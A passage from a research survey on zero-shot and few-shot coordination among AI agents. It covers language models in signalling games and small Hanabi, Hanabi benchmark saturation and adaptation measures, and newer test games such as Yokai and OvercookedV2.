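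A model with one natural convention should coordinate perfectly with itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling models that their partner was an identical copy. Without this information, GPT-5.2 playing as Alice revealed the animal about 75% of the time. With it, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

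Models also failed to agree when they wrote complete strategies as computer programs. Many matched the options in order, but some put "on" first and others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. Alphabetical order can also fail if the agents read descriptions in different languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" but the German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Shared habits learned from text can still help. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, programs written by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 because nearly all of them used A for card 1 and C for card 2. An agent that ignored the labels would have no reason to prefer this convention, so it would have to choose the safe option, worth 8 points.

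#### A smaller version of Hanabi

Hayler and colleagues also tested models on Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. The maximum score is 9, and the team has three information tokens and one life, so a single misplay reduces the score to 0. The models scored well below the 7.7 points that PPO with a high entropy coefficient achieves.

One game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shows how a mismatch happens. The yellow 1 was already on the table, so the second yellow 1 in GPT-5.2's hand was useless. An earlier hint had identified that card as a 1. GPT-5.2 had also just drawn a red 1, which was playable. Gemini then gave a hint that identified both cards as 1s. Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 already knew the older card was a 1, so the new information concerned the red one.

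GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would point only to useful cards, so it concluded that both cards were playable. It played the older one, and the team scored 0.

This assumption matches an H-Group rule that Gemini broke. But if GPT-5.2 had followed the H-Group's rule for finding the main card in a hint, it would have identified the red 1, which had not been hinted before. Either model could have prevented the mistake by following the whole system, so recognising a few human conventions is not enough if the partner uses different ones.

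### More reasoning and a shared principle

Higher reasoning effort has mixed effects on how well models play. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points at low effort and 0.9 at high effort, where it more often assumed that a shared convention existed. Newer models improved with effort, but by very different amounts. The table shows how often they revealed the animal, which is the best choice when playing with a stranger.

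| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same written principle, which was to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. Other-Play uses a similar idea, but its developers agree on a training rule instead of a piece of text. With this principle, all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every round of the cat-and-dog game. Showing the models examples of successful coordination in other games was much less reliable.

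The principle can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can work out a code from the early rounds and use it in the later ones. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the principle. With it, they averaged 50.0 because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. GPT-5.2's average fell from 82.7 to 50.0.

The researchers also used a program to search for a better principle by repeatedly rewriting and testing the text. The resulting principle is to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten version did across the small games, but neither improved scores in three-colour Hanabi.

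### Which errors can the evidence separate?

A language model can misplay because it loses track of the cards, plans badly from accurate information, or interprets a hint differently from its partner. Tracking errors are the easiest to identify, since researchers can compare the model's record of the cards with the true one. The drop in score with the Mycroft prompt is a less precise measure of these errors, because that prompt also removes the list of what partners know and asks the model to write much more.

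Some planning errors are also obvious. One model played a green 5 on a green stack that had reached only 2 and explained that this would add three points, although the prompt included the rule that stacks must go up in order. This mistake can be explained without a lost hint or a private convention.

Level 1 Off-Belief Learning agents score about 21 points with two players while using almost no conventions. The best language model averaged 17.6, even though a program supplied the deductions from hints and the scoring was more generous. A lack of conventions therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall. The models must also have planned badly or inferred meanings that their partners did not intend, but average scores cannot show how much each contributed.

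The cat-and-dog game isolates coordination better than Hanabi does because players have no old hints to track and very little to plan. Even in this game, Hayler and colleagues cannot tell whether models fail to notice that no convention exists or reason poorly about how their partner will respond.

In three-colour Hanabi, they attribute most failures to mismatched conventions, based on the models' written reasoning, but a failure can have more than one cause. In the game that ended with the useless yellow 1, GPT-5.2 misread the hint and also risked the team's only life on that reading. It could see two red 1s and two green 1s in Gemini's hand, so counting the remaining cards would have shown at least a one-in-three chance that the card it played was another yellow 1.

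## Is Hanabi still a hard test, and what does it leave out?

Agents now play Hanabi almost perfectly with copies of themselves, and the best two-player agents do about as well with agents from other runs of the same program. These two tests therefore no longer distinguish well between good methods. Adapting to an unfamiliar partner within a few games remains hard, and newer benchmarks test skills that Hanabi never requires.

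### Where little room remains

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that searches during play. The table compares Ataraxos's average scores over 10,000 games with the best older results. For two players, those came from a learned network, and for larger teams, from hat codes.

| Players | Ataraxos | Perfect games | Best older average |
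|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 77.5% | 24.66 |
| 3 | 24.86 | 89.9% | 24.83 |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88.4% | 24.96 |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58.1% | 24.94 |

Ataraxos narrowly beats the hat code with three players but is half a point behind it with five. In the two-player game, no new method could add more than about 0.35 points.

Cross-play has improved in the same way. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the two-player gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 8.6% with Other-Play to less than 0.1% with high-entropy PPO. It concludes that Hanabi is losing its value as the main test of zero-shot coordination.

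That is fair for two players, but with five, the best cross-play average is 23.59, more than a point below the hat codes' score. Agents also have some room to improve with human proxies. The best two-player entry in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* scored 1.7 points less with the proxies than the proxies score with each other.

### Learning about a partner from ten games

When Bard and colleagues proposed the benchmark in 2019, they wanted agents to learn about an unfamiliar team before joining it. They recommended this protocol:

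1. Researchers set aside a pool of agents with varied strategies that the tested agent has never met.
2. They choose a team from the pool and show the agent ten games that this team played by itself.
3. The agent takes a random seat in the team and plays one game.
4. The researchers reset the agent's memory before the next trial.

Each team should get at least 1,000 trials, with at least 100 different sets of sample games. In larger teams, copies of one pool agent fill all the other seats. Otherwise, two different pool agents might misunderstand each other and make the team fail through no fault of the tested agent.

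Bard and colleagues also considered giving the agent ten practice games instead of ten records. They preferred records because these show how the team plays when its members understand one another.

Researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, followed this protocol. Most later studies measure cross-play, in which agents meet without sample games and usually share a training method. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, describe this as a shift away from the original challenge, which had left many details open. Hui and colleagues used a pool of 40 unfamiliar agents, but they tested zero-shot play. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides records before the test, but these are thousands of human games, and the partners are always the same few proxies.

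#### How quickly do agents adapt?

No agent can suit every partner if it always responds to a hint in the same way, because partners' conventions can conflict. Nekoei and colleagues therefore propose testing few-shot coordination, the ability to improve with a new partner over a few games. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points an agent misses while it adapts:

R = T · C* − E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T].

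T is the number of games, C_t is the score in game *t*, and C* is the best possible score with that partner, which is set at 25.

Regret alone does not show whether an agent has adapted. Suppose one agent scores 10 in each of its first five games and 20 in each of the next five. It has scored 150 of a possible 250 points, so its regret is 100. An agent that scores 15 in all ten games has the same regret but has learned nothing about its partner. Nekoei and colleagues acknowledge that the starting score can dominate the measure, so they also report scores at different stages.

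The researchers tested five agents: two kinds of ordinary self-play agent, an Other-Play version of each, and an Off-Belief Learning agent. Each agent continued training by Q-learning with unfamiliar partners whose policies stayed fixed. The partners came in three groups of five, and the groups differed in how well their members could play with one another.

The agents needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained by other methods. Even with careful tuning, none adapted well in fewer than thousands of games. In the most varied group, ordinary Q-learning and Off-Belief Learning started with similar scores. Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, but Off-Belief Learning overtook it after about 200,000. Its final lead is partly due to the choice of partners, which included another Off-Belief Learning agent. The Other-Play agents ended up with lower scores than their ordinary counterparts,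 so training an agent to play well with new partners from the start does not necessarily help it improve afterwards.

Fast adaptation may still be possible despite these results. The agents' earlier training had not rewarded them for adapting, and Nekoei and colleagues were not surprised that the agents adapted slowly. The agents also had to adapt by changing their network weights, which usually takes many examples. An agent could instead learn to use its memory to recognise a partner's habits.

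*On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) tests a faster approach, in which the agent keeps a set of known policies and estimates which one its partner is using. Suppose two policies are equally likely at first, and the partner takes three actions that each have an 80% chance under the first policy and a 20% chance under the second. By Bayes' rule, the first policy becomes 64 times as likely as the second. The calculation is harder in Hanabi because the partner's choices depend on cards the agent cannot see.

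The paper tests the method with and without the partner's policy in the set. Nekoei and colleagues point out that the method works well only if the set contains a policy similar to the partner's. A stranger with new conventions may not resemble any policy in the set.

### Changing the number of players

People who have learned Hanabi with two players can join a game with four, but most learning agents cannot, because a network built for one team size has the wrong input and output sizes for another. In the Hanabi Learning Environment, the length of the observation depends on the number of players, and the number of possible actions rises from 20 with two players to 48 with five (four plays, four discards and ten hints for each of four partners).

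*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by describing the game in words. Its agent, R3D2, reads a text listing the lives, tokens, stacks, partners' hands and known hints. Its actions are also short texts, such as "reveal blue 2", which gives player 2 a hint about blue. An extra partner makes the description longer but does not change its format.

One part of the network turns the description into a list of numbers, *f*(*s*), and another does the same for each action, *g*(*a*). In the older design on which R3D2 is based, the value of an action is

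Q(*s*, *a*) = *f*(*s*) · *g*(*a*).

R3D2 combines the two lists in a slightly more complicated way, but it also rates actions one at a time, so it can handle any number of them. Both parts include a memory for earlier turns and layers from TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model.

The researchers trained separate R3D2 agents for each team size and another version on all four sizes, with the same total amount of training. In two-player games, R3D2 did about as well with agents from other training runs (cross-play) as with its own copies (self-play). With three to five players, the R3D2 agents trained for one team size scored above 15 points in both. Ordinary Q-learning and Other-Play agents scored higher in self-play but did poorly in cross-play.

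Sudhakar and colleagues tested transfer by putting agents trained for one team size into games of another size, alongside agents trained for the new size. R3D2 agents could cooperate in these mixed teams, and agents from larger games generally transferred better than agents from smaller ones. The version trained on all sizes did about as well as those trained on a single size, though it was somewhat weaker with two players and stronger with five.

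An agent that read the same text descriptions but chose from a fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play and transferred less well, especially from large teams to small ones, so the text alone did not produce these results.

R3D2's flexibility seems to lower its scores. High-entropy PPO later averaged more than 24 points in three-player cross-play without using text, so text descriptions aren't necessary for separate training runs to be compatible. R3D2's clearer advantage is that one network can play at every team size. The small language model trained in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* can also do this, although it scores much lower.

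### Yokai: moving cards and unreliable hints

Ruhdorfer and colleagues propose another cooperative card game, Yokai, as a harder test of zero-shot coordination. Players must sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour without talking. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards and moves one. The player then either turns over a new hint card or places a hint card that is already face up.

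A hint card may show several colours, and players may place it on a card whose colour it does not show. Hints can therefore be ambiguous or false, whereas Hanabi's rules require every hint to be true. Players must also keep track of cards that move around the table.

At the start of a turn, a player may end the game. If all the cards are grouped correctly, the team scores

5 × hint cards still face down + 2 × hint cards turned over but not placed + correct hints − wrong hints.

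The small two-player version has nine cards and four hint cards. A team that wins after placing all four hint cards correctly scores 4, while one that wins with two placed correctly and two still face down scores 12. If the cards are not grouped correctly when the game ends, the team earns nothing or loses points, so players have to judge when they jointly know enough to stop.

The researchers trained 12 agents with each method. To separate coordination from memory, they let agents see the colours of cards they had already looked at, even after those cards moved. The Off-Belief Learning row shows level 4, the level that did best in cross-play.

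| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games ended early and won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| High-entropy PPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Off-Belief Learning | 4.5 | 2.8 | 53% |

Five people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games without the memory aid. That sample is small, so the comparison is only rough, but the agents clearly have room to improve.

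Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that methods rank differently in Yokai than in Hanabi, where high-entropy PPO does best and Other-Play worst. There is strong evidence that Other-Play beats Off-Belief Learning in Yokai. Other-Play's lead over high-entropy PPO is less certain, because the PPO average has a standard error of 0.8 points.

Some assumptions that were easy to satisfy in Hanabi are also harder to satisfy in Yokai. Each turn has four steps, so Off-Belief Learning has to simulate eight steps before the same player acts again, instead of two in Hanabi. Other-Play has to account for rotations of the table as well as colour swaps. Its cross-play average was 2.1 points with colour swaps alone and 4.8 with rotations included.

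Larger versions of Yokai are currently too hard to be useful tests of coordination. With three players, high-entropy agents learned to end the game on the first turn. With four players, every method averaged less than 1 point, even in self-play. PPO also averaged less than 1 point in self-play in the two-player game with 16 cards. When agents can't play well with copies of themselves, we can learn little about their conventions from a low cross-play score.

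### OvercookedV2: agreeing on a signal during the game

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering dishes. Researchers often use the game to test cooperation with strangers, but both cooks can see everything. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated whether poor cross-play in this game comes from clashing conventions.

Ten PPO agents trained in the usual way. Ten others practised from starting positions that had come up when agents from different runs played together. These ten still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not agree on conventions with the other agents.

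The change raised the average cross-play score from 138 to 193 in one kitchen, from 96 to 198 in another and from 59 to 140 in a third. Agents had often failed because an unfamiliar partner led them into positions they had never practised. Gessler and colleagues conclude that these failures explain most of the gap between self-play and cross-play. Their conclusion is convincing for the first kitchen, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8. In the other two, gaps of 71 and 44 points remained, so clashing strategies may still have played a part.

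Their new version, OvercookedV2, limits how far each cook can see and hides the recipe from at least one of them. It includes three kinds of coordination problem:

- **Grounded communication.** The cook who knows the recipe can press a button to reveal it, at a cost. This is a longer version of the cat-and-dog game.
- **Forming a protocol.** There is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can try a signal, see the result and agree on its meaning as they play.
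- **Demonstration.** The cooks get neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can show the recipe only by starting to prepare it.

The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores in one kitchen of each kind. Wrong deliveries cost points, so scores can be negative.

| Training method | Grounded | Protocol | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 / −55 | 194 / −30 | 172 / 36 |
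| Varied starting positions | 156 / −17 | 137 / −12 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 175 / −11 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 95 / 23 | 22 / 1 |

Practising from varied positions helps a lot in the demonstration kitchen, but not enough in the other two. No method does well in cross-play in the protocol kitchen, where agents trained to follow fixed conventions would have to learn a new partner's signals during the game. Bard and colleagues wanted to test this kind of adaptation.

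The comparison omits Off-Belief Learning, which Gessler and colleagues expected to do well with the button and badly without it. The comparison also predates the high-entropy results in Hanabi, so stronger methods may already exist for some of these kitchens.

### Are random seeds a fair substitute for different developers?

Zero-shot coordination is meant for agents from independent developers, but researchers usually test it by running one program several times with different random seeds. Two teams implementing the same method might make different choices in their code, so agents that cooperate across seeds might still fail to cooperate with agents from another team's program.

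Wolski and colleagues tested this with Other-Play, using PPO for training. They created 22 implementations by varying details such as network type, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and discount factor. They trained eight agents with each, 176 in total.

Half the implementations scored below 5 points in self-play, so the researchers discarded them. They then compared cross-play within and between the remaining 11.

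| Partners | Mean cross-play | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The 0.04-point difference is negligible. The intervals allow for a real difference of a few tenths of a point, but there is no sign of the collapse that would make tests with different seeds misleading.

The experiment used Yokai, not Hanabi, and tested only one coordination method and one underlying algorithm. The implementations also came from one research group. Independent developers might disagree about more than code details. In Ruhdorfer and colleagues' tests, for example, the choice of symmetries made a large difference to Other-Play. If one developer noticed only the colour swaps and another also noticed the rotations, their agents could be very different.

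Cross-play between implementations also leaves open how agents will do with partners trained by another method, which was Off-Belief Learning's weakness in Hanabi.

### What Hanabi leaves out

Hanabi's rules leave out some parts of cooperation. Ana and Ben share a score, so they never have to bargain over who benefits. They also know exactly what earns a point, whereas in many joint tasks people have to find out what a partner wants before they can help. OvercookedV2 includes a little of this, because one cook has to find out which dish to make, but the cooks' interests still match.

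Hanabi players also cannot discuss misunderstandings during a game. If Ben misreads a hint, he cannot ask what Ana meant, and she cannot suggest a clearer convention for next time. A good Hanabi agent may therefore not know how to ask a question when it is unsure, which people do constantly when they cooperate.

Because Hanabi players take turns, agents also don't have to decide when to act. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) studies this problem in The Mind, a cooperative game with cards numbered from 1 to 100. Two players see only their own cards and must play all the cards in ascending order, without turns or communication. Players should play low cards soon and wait before playing high ones, so a delay gives the partner information about the player's cards. People can pick up similar clues from pauses in Hanabi, but the standard software gives agents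 no information about time.

The software also keeps track of hints by default, so default scores don't measure how well agents remember them. A memory aid like this can matter a lot. In Yokai without one, Other-Play agents with the usual network averaged 0 points, and agents with a more powerful memory averaged only 0.3.

Gessler and colleagues have a different objection. They argue that Hanabi combines too many difficulties in one game, which makes training take a lot of compute and agents' behaviour hard to interpret. They also warn that researchers may develop methods that work well in Hanabi but in few other settings. The poor results of high-entropy PPO in larger Yokai games support that warning.

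But Hanabi's narrow rules also make some causes of failure easier to isolate. Researchers can calculate exactly how risky a play was, given the literal content of the hints. They know all the colour symmetries, so they can test whether colour conventions explain a failure. They can also replay the same shuffle with another partner. Because agents play so well with their own copies, a large drop with a stranger is unlikely to come from weak play in general. Researchers cannot yet make that inference in the larger versions of Yokai.

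Training agents on smaller versions of Hanabi takes less computation. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a game with three colours and three ranks, in which each training run takes 30 million steps on one graphics processor. This made it practical to train 20 agents, ten with each of two methods, and test every pairing. Small games can also give early clues about the full game, as they did for Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy training.
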